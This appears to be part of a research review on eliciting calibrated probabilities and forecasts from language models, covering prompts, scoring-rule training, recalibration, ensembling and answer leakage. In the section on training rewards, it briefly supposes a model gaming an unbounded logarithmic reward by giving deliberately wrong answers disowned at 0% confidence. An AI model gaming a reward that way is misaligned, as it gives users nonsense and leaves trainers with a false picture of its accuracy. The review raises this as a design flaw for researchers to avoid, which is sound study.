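The correction helped every model, though nearly all of Llama's gain came from sampling. These results used token probabilities as the confidence ratings. When GPT-4.1 instead wrote its confidence as a number and token probabilities were unavailable, the full method still had a lower calibration error than sampling (0.161 against 0.220), but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 61% of the time, compared with 75% for sampling. The Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.251 and 0.252.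 In that setting, the method mainly lowered the model's confidence overall.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that the ratings must come from separate conversations. If all the claims appear together, the model can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up, which hides the conflict that the method relies on. In their experiments with Qwen3 8B, the total tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong, so a high total is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

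Separate conversations may matter less when the options are few and cover every possibility. Jhang gave four models problems with three such options. When the model had to make its probabilities total 100%, the average error was 8.7 points. Dropping that requirement and rescaling the numbers afterward reduced the error to 7.4 points, and asking about each option in a separate conversation before rescaling reduced it to 7.0. The difference between 7.4 and 7.0 could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests also found slightly better Brier scores when a model's numbers were rescaled afterward than when the model was required to make them total 100%.

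### Natural frequencies and worked steps

Natural frequencies help people with Bayes' theorem, but they may be unnecessary for models. Jhang tested six model configurations on medical-test problems and similar ones, with tables that gave the figures either as percentages or as counts out of 10,000. With percentages, all six, including the small Qwen3 8B, were already so close to the correct answers that using counts left almost nothing to improve.

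Problems told as stories are harder than tables. In an exploratory test with eight such stories, Qwen3 8B's single answers on the usual scale from 0 to 100 missed by 37 points on average, and the model often repeated a percentage from the story. Its errors were smaller on unfamiliar scales, such as 0 to 13, which suggested that such a scale might stop the copying. In a larger experiment with four models, unfamiliar scales cut exact copies of the story's percentages from 31% of responses to about 1%, but errors grew by about 7 points. After conversion to percentages, the answers matched the story's figures about as often as on the usual scale.

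Telling a model to use natural frequencies doesn't ensure that it will. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, Araya (2025) gave Gemini and ChatGPT a puzzle about a hidden card and told them to use Gigerenzer's strategy. Gemini started with 100 hypothetical scenarios but soon went back to percentages, and it reached the right conclusion through a faulty argument. ChatGPT solved the puzzle first with Bayes' theorem and then with 1,000 cases. This is only one puzzle from early 2025, so it doesn't show how common the difficulty is.

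Breaking a problem into steps is meant to help people who would otherwise judge a complicated question as a whole. A prompt to do this was by far the best of the four in Jhang's experiment, but the steps have to suit the problem. Jhang also tried a prompt with three fixed steps: state a starting probability, say how far the evidence should shift it, and give the result. On the stories, this reduced the average error of Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, from 24.1 to 16.7 points but raised GPT-4o mini's from 15.7 to 25.4. The steps didn't fit the weighted averages, which have no starting probability to update, and GPT-4o mini's error on them rose from 13.7 to 28.5 points.

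Forecasts are also harder because each step is a guess. If a model starts from a 20% chance that a bridge will close, and a new crack should double the odds, the right answer is 33%. If the model guesses that the crack quadruples the odds, it will answer 50%, even with correct arithmetic.

### Prompts for better forecasts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of forecasting prompts. The study tested 37 instructions, each added to the same basic request for a probability, on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 100 questions were about events the models could not have learned about in training, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The table shows how some of the instructions changed the Brier score, which averaged about 0.21. A negative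 change is an improvement.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event has happened, or has not, and explain why (a "premortem") | −0.008 |
| Act as an expert forecaster | −0.001 |
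| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and both made the forecasts worse. Bold forecasts score better only if the reasons behind them are good, and the Bayesian prompt produced the boldest ones, on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the basic request.

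The experiment could have missed small benefits. The standard error for each prompt was about 0.005, so an improvement smaller than about 0.011 (5% of the average score) would have been hard to distinguish from zero even without the correction. For comparison, the forecasting course for people improved scores by 6% to 11%. A simpler analysis did favor the prompts about 100 similar cases and past events. But when Schoenegger and colleagues combined those two prompts in a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, scores improved by only 0.004. No combination was significantly better than the basic request. A prompt written by experienced forecasters, which asked for a series of odds under different conditions, was significantly worse, by 0.023.

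Asking for reasons against a forecast is meant to counter people's habit of looking for support for what they already believe. Asking models for such reasons risks overcorrection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models weighted advice against their answer far more heavily than advice supporting it. The advice was presented as coming from another model, so a model's own objections might affect it less.

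Prompts that instruct a model to act as an expert often include other advice. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reproduces one that combines the role of "a superforecaster who has a strong track record" with an explanation of the Brier score and a recommendation to start from comparable past events. In Schoenegger and colleagues' tests, a short version of the expert role changed the score by −0.001 and a long one by −0.002.

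Results on newer models are consistent with these findings. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests two alternatives to its main prompt on recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. One prompt asked the model to consider a structured set of comparable studies, and the other asked it to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither systematically improved accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that an automated search for a better prompt barely affected performance.

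One likely reason is that these prompts give the model no new information about the event. A person who learns to start from past frequencies can look them up, but a model without a search tool has to rely on what it learned in training. It may also already use that knowledge without being reminded.

### Asking afresh

People remember their earlier answers, but a language model has no access to earlier conversations unless the software includes them in the prompt. A researcher can therefore ask about the same bridge closure in 40 separate conversations without earlier answers affecting later ones. These would cover four forms of the question (a percentage, odds, a bet and a decision), each asked with the options in both orders and repeated five times.

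Within a conversation, an earlier answer does affect a later one. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it advice and asked for a final answer. The model's first answer was visible in half the trials and replaced with "xx" in the other half. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to get an independent second answer.

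Sending questions separately is safer than sending them together. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether a model's answers depend on the other questions in a request. Nineteen models that process each question independently passed every test. In two others, the questions can affect one another, and reversing their order left the answers unchanged in only 13% of tests for one model and 4% for the other.

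Asking a model about each statement in a new conversation also reveals contradictions that asking about them all in one conversation can hide. Tomasz, for example, can't be more likely to be a truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. In Jhang's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated such combinations 2 to 3 points higher, relative to the less likely part alone, when each statement had its own conversation than when all the statements appeared together. Separate conversations are therefore the better way to check whether a model's judgments conflict, though asking for them together may work better for someone who only needs a consistent set of numbers.

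Starting a new conversation each time removes the influence of earlier answers, but not the errors that the model makes in every conversation. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) compares repeated answers from one model to the "crowd within" a person, and the same limit applies to both. If a model's training has led it to overestimate how often old bridges close, it will do so in all 40 conversations.

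## Tests on language models of remedies that score, correct or combine answers

If a model makes the same error in every conversation, rewording the question may not remove it. Researchers can use known outcomes to score the model's forecasts and train it on those scores, or to correct its numbers afterward. Both approaches have lowered Brier scores by about 5% to 11% in recent forecasting experiments, but a correction that helped one system made another worse. Combining several answers also helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent, because the answers tend to share errors.

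### Telling a model how it will be scored

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their true credence. A good score doesn't reward a language model unless someone uses the score to train it, so a scoring rule in a prompt works only as an instruction. In Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of forecasting prompts, the prompt about a scoring rule worsened the Brier score by 0.006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

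In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, with and without a statement that their answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the statement changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did. The answers of the smaller Llama 4 Scout changed substantially more. The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would be expected if the models already reported their credences, but also if they ignored the statement.

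Scoring instructions can have a different purpose, which is to tell a model when to admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Someone with confidence p who answers can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty should be 3 points, but the paper prints 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes. With a penalty of 2, someone who is 70% sure gains 0.1 points on average by answering, although the instruction is to abstain. Small slips like this can make a model look disobedient when the prompt contradicts itself.

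### Training on the score

Using the score as a training reward changes the model itself. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events with known outcomes. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and training raised the probability of responses that scored better than the average of the eight. Suppose two of the forecasts are 20% and 60% and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, so training favors the reasoning that led to 20%. Over thousands of questions, this should move the forecasts toward the true frequencies.

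The researchers repeated the training with five strictly proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 other questions. The table shows the original model and three of these versions. The last column gives how often an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
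| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every event a 28.5% chance, the share of events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training on the Brier score roughly halved the calibration error but improved the ordering of events by likelihood by only 2.6 percentage points.

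All five rules reward honest forecasts, but they penalize errors differently. For an event that happens, a 1% forecast receives twice the logarithmic penalty of a 10% forecast, but a Brier penalty only 21% higher. The model trained with the logarithmic rule had the lowest calibration error. When Turtel and colleagues trained the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, small differences in overall accuracy varied from run to run, so the table doesn't show which of the two rules is better.

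The test questions came from the same kinds of news as the training questions, and all of them asked for a probability between 0 and 1. The gains therefore extend to new questions, but the experiment doesn't show whether they extend to new subjects or to other formats, such as odds or ranges. They may not, because the models may have learned in part that the answer is usually no. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. Asking each question in the negative would test this, since the usual answer would then be yes.

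*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work of this kind also improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but warns that long training can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. Stopping the training early is one way to prevent this.

For questions of fact, a model has to be rewarded for its answer as well as its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize guessing. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is

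p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is larger for better answers. The paper proves that any bounded proper scoring rule can be used in this way. The logarithmic score is unbounded and can fail. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. The model would do better by giving nonsense and disowning it.

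*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type penalty directly to the tokens that express confidence. If a model is right 62% of the time and can choose only multiples of ten, it minimizes its expected penalty by putting all the probability on "60".

### Correcting the numbers afterward

Recalibration leaves the model alone and changes its numbers. The most common method, called Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

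corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

Forecasts move away from 50% when a is above 1 and toward 50% when a is below 1. The constant b raises or lowers all forecasts. For example, a forecast of 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 1.44, which is a probability of about 81%.

This correction lowers the expected Brier score of 70% forecasts by about 0.012 if they come true 81% of the time, but raises it by the same amount if they come true 70% of the time. The correction keeps forecasts in the same order when a is positive, so it doesn't help a model that can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

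Recalibration can match much of what training achieves. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a correction for each model and subject on half the cases and applied it to the other half. These corrections lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage therefore came from how they used the probability scale.

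*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, makes ten forecasts and combines them. Its developers compared several corrections on 498 questions. Without a correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on other questions from the same test | Fitted on a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression (a flexible curve that never falls) | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
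| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling lost about half its benefit, and isotonic regression lost most of its, when the developers fitted them on a different test. The developers chose to multiply the log-odds by a fixed √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work. This gave 0.1076 without fitting. They also found such corrections more reliable than changes to the prompt.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same multiplier to forecasts by a newer system, GPT-5.1 with a search tool, and the Brier score became 1.7% worse. The model, the search method and the questions had all changed, so the cause is uncertain. The multiplier may have helped AIA Forecaster because it was applied to an average of ten forecasts, and averages are often too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each find a different piece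 of evidence that justifies 70%. If the two pieces are independent, someone who has both should say about 84%, but the average is still 70%. Consistent with this, a multiplier of about 1.7 also improved the combined forecasts of skilled human forecasters.

A correction may not carry over between kinds of question either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a shared correction with a separate adjustment for each of nine sources of questions. According to the paper, its results for past questions may be too favorable, because forecasts made on other dates for the same question could remain in the data used to fit the correction.

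Less evidence exists about answer formats, but one correction is unlikely to fit them all. Lu and colleagues found that models prefer the word "No", so a credence read from the token probability of "Yes" would need an upward correction. The same correction could make an accurate written percentage too high. Anyone who changes the format or the model version should check the correction on new outcomes before using it.

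### Averaging answers with shared errors

The earlier formula for averaging several estimates in one response also applies to answers from separate conversations, prompts or models. In terms of variance, for n answers whose errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of ρ, it gives

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The first term does not depend on the number of answers. With ρ = 0.6, averaging ten answers leaves 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the variance, so it removes 36%, compared with 90% if the answers were independent. Averaging an unlimited number of answers with the same ρ would remove 40%.

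*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved forecasting questions and found an even higher average correlation between their errors, 0.77. At that level, averaging the three models' answers removes about 15% of the variance of the errors. All three models also overestimated how often the answer was yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging can't remove a bias they share.

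The correlation doesn't establish Spiro's conclusion that the models act like "a single oracle with noise". Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. If three people each correctly put every event in a set at 30%, their errors on each event are all +0.3 or all −0.7, so the errors have a correlation of 1 even though nobody has made a mistake. The correlation still helps predict how much averaging will improve a Brier score. It is comparable with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people only if those come from the same kind of question.

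Averaging repeated forecasts by one system brings modest gains. Averaging ten runs lowered AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, or 3.6%, and the median did about as well as the mean. Yuan and colleagues improved the score by 6.6% by averaging ten runs. By the formula, these gains imply that the errors of different runs have correlations of about 0.96 and 0.93, though much of this correlation must arise because the runs are scored against the same outcomes. On a larger set of questions, the first five runs gave AIA Forecaster most of the benefit.

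Averaging AIA Forecaster's ten forecasts worked better than asking a model to choose the best one. The chosen forecasts scored 0.1191. Schoenegger and colleagues similarly found that telling a model to propose several forecasts and select one made it less accurate. A model that searched for more evidence where the ten forecasts disagreed did better, at 0.1125, but it had new information.

Averaging a model's answers over several wordings of a question can reduce errors caused by a particular wording, such as the noise that Potash measured, but it cannot reduce the model's persistent conflicts.

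Using different models can help more, if they make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) scored 101 possible teams of five forecasts on 113 questions. The best team had two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

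Disagreement helps because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. If two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better than the models' average score but worse than the better model's.

A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nothing in the votes showed which one.

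Stronger models may benefit less from averaging. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. It also describes a 2025 study that asked each model for the same rough estimate 30 times and took the median. This helped weak models a lot but did not help the strongest.

### Making related forecasts agree

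Forecasters can also combine answers to different questions, as in the earlier example of adjusting an engineer's conflicting answers about a bridge. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. They also devised ArbitrageForecaster, which replaces inconsistent forecasts with a consistent set, chosen by the profit a bettor could make from the inconsistency. When it applies several checks in turn, it has to weight them, because averaging two estimates and then averaging the result with a third would give the third half the weight and the others a quarter each.

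Yuan and colleagues tested whether revising a language model's forecasts makes them more accurate. For each forecasting question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader or narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revised each forecast. The test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of both forecasting models.

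| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the order between broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs on the original question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four, so perfect consistency is a poor goal in itself. Averaging ten runs roughly halved the violations, although it is not designed to remove them, which suggests that much of the inconsistency was random variation between answers. Some of the benefit of a repair probably also comes from averaging out this variation, since asking about the negation gives a second estimate of the same event.

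Making a model's answers consistent can make the forecast that matters less accurate. Suppose the true chance of a closure is 20%, and a model correctly estimates it at 20% but puts the chance of staying open at 60%. The nearest pair of answers that adds up to 100% is 30% and 70%. This correction brings the second answer 10 points closer to the truth and halves the total squared error, but someone who only wanted to know the chance of a closure now has a forecast that is 10 points too high.

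The reasoning helps show which answer deserves more trust. For example, one forecast may rest on a news report that the other missed. When Yuan and colleagues trained their model without the reasoning, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so training on outcomes alone doesn't account for most of the gain.

### Weighting models that may have seen the answers

Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. This requires that the experts not already know the answers, but a language model's training data may have included them. Suppose a language model reproduces all ten answers from its training data and gives very narrow ranges around them, each covering 1% of the background range. If the true values fall just above and just below its medians equally often, its calibration score is 0.55 and its information score is 3.8. The product is about 2.1,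 compared with 0.46 for Carla, the well-calibrated engineer in the earlier example. In a panel with Carla, the language model would get 82% of the weight, even if it had no information about the questions of interest.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how much models' memory of outcomes can distort their ranking. Fifteen models without internet access gave probabilities for prediction-market questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and for 44% of the later ones. On the original set of 208 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second and the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked fourteenth. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, Opus ranked ninth and Llama ranked sixth.

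Douven then used 160 older questions to learn how to weight the models, and applied the weights to those 94 newer ones. A weighted combination scored 0.241, a small neural network 0.264 and the simple average 0.313, so the weights helped even though the older questions may have leaked. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which means the simple average was far too confident, and part of the improvement may come from moving its forecasts toward 50%. The weighted combination also ordered events better, with 63% correct compared with 50% for the simple average.

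These weights were also very different from Cooke's. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, which Cooke's model never allows, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight was almost unrelated to its accuracy. It was moderately correlated (0.48) with how much the model's errors differed from the others', but with only 15 models this could be due to chance. The study supports learning a combination from past questions, but it does not show whether Cooke's scores would work.

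Models can't have memorized the answers to questions that resolve after their training ends, and researchers can now produce such questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Human reviewers checked 100 of the questions and found four errors in how the agents had resolved them. More capable models forecast better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, where lower is better.

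Search tools can reintroduce leakage by returning information from after the supposed date of the forecast. AIA Forecaster's developers estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained such information, because web pages change and search filters miss some of the changed pages. Even under pessimistic assumptions, this altered the Brier score by less than 1%, but a weaker filter could change the score more. Testing forecasts on events whose outcomes are not yet known removes the risk.

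Ten or fifteen fresh questions, the usual number in Cooke's model, are too few to compare language models on yes-or-no events. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. It takes about 340 independent questions for that difference to be twice its standard error. By the time that many questions have resolved, the developer may have released a new version of the model, and the weight given to its answers and the corrections applied to them would need checking again.
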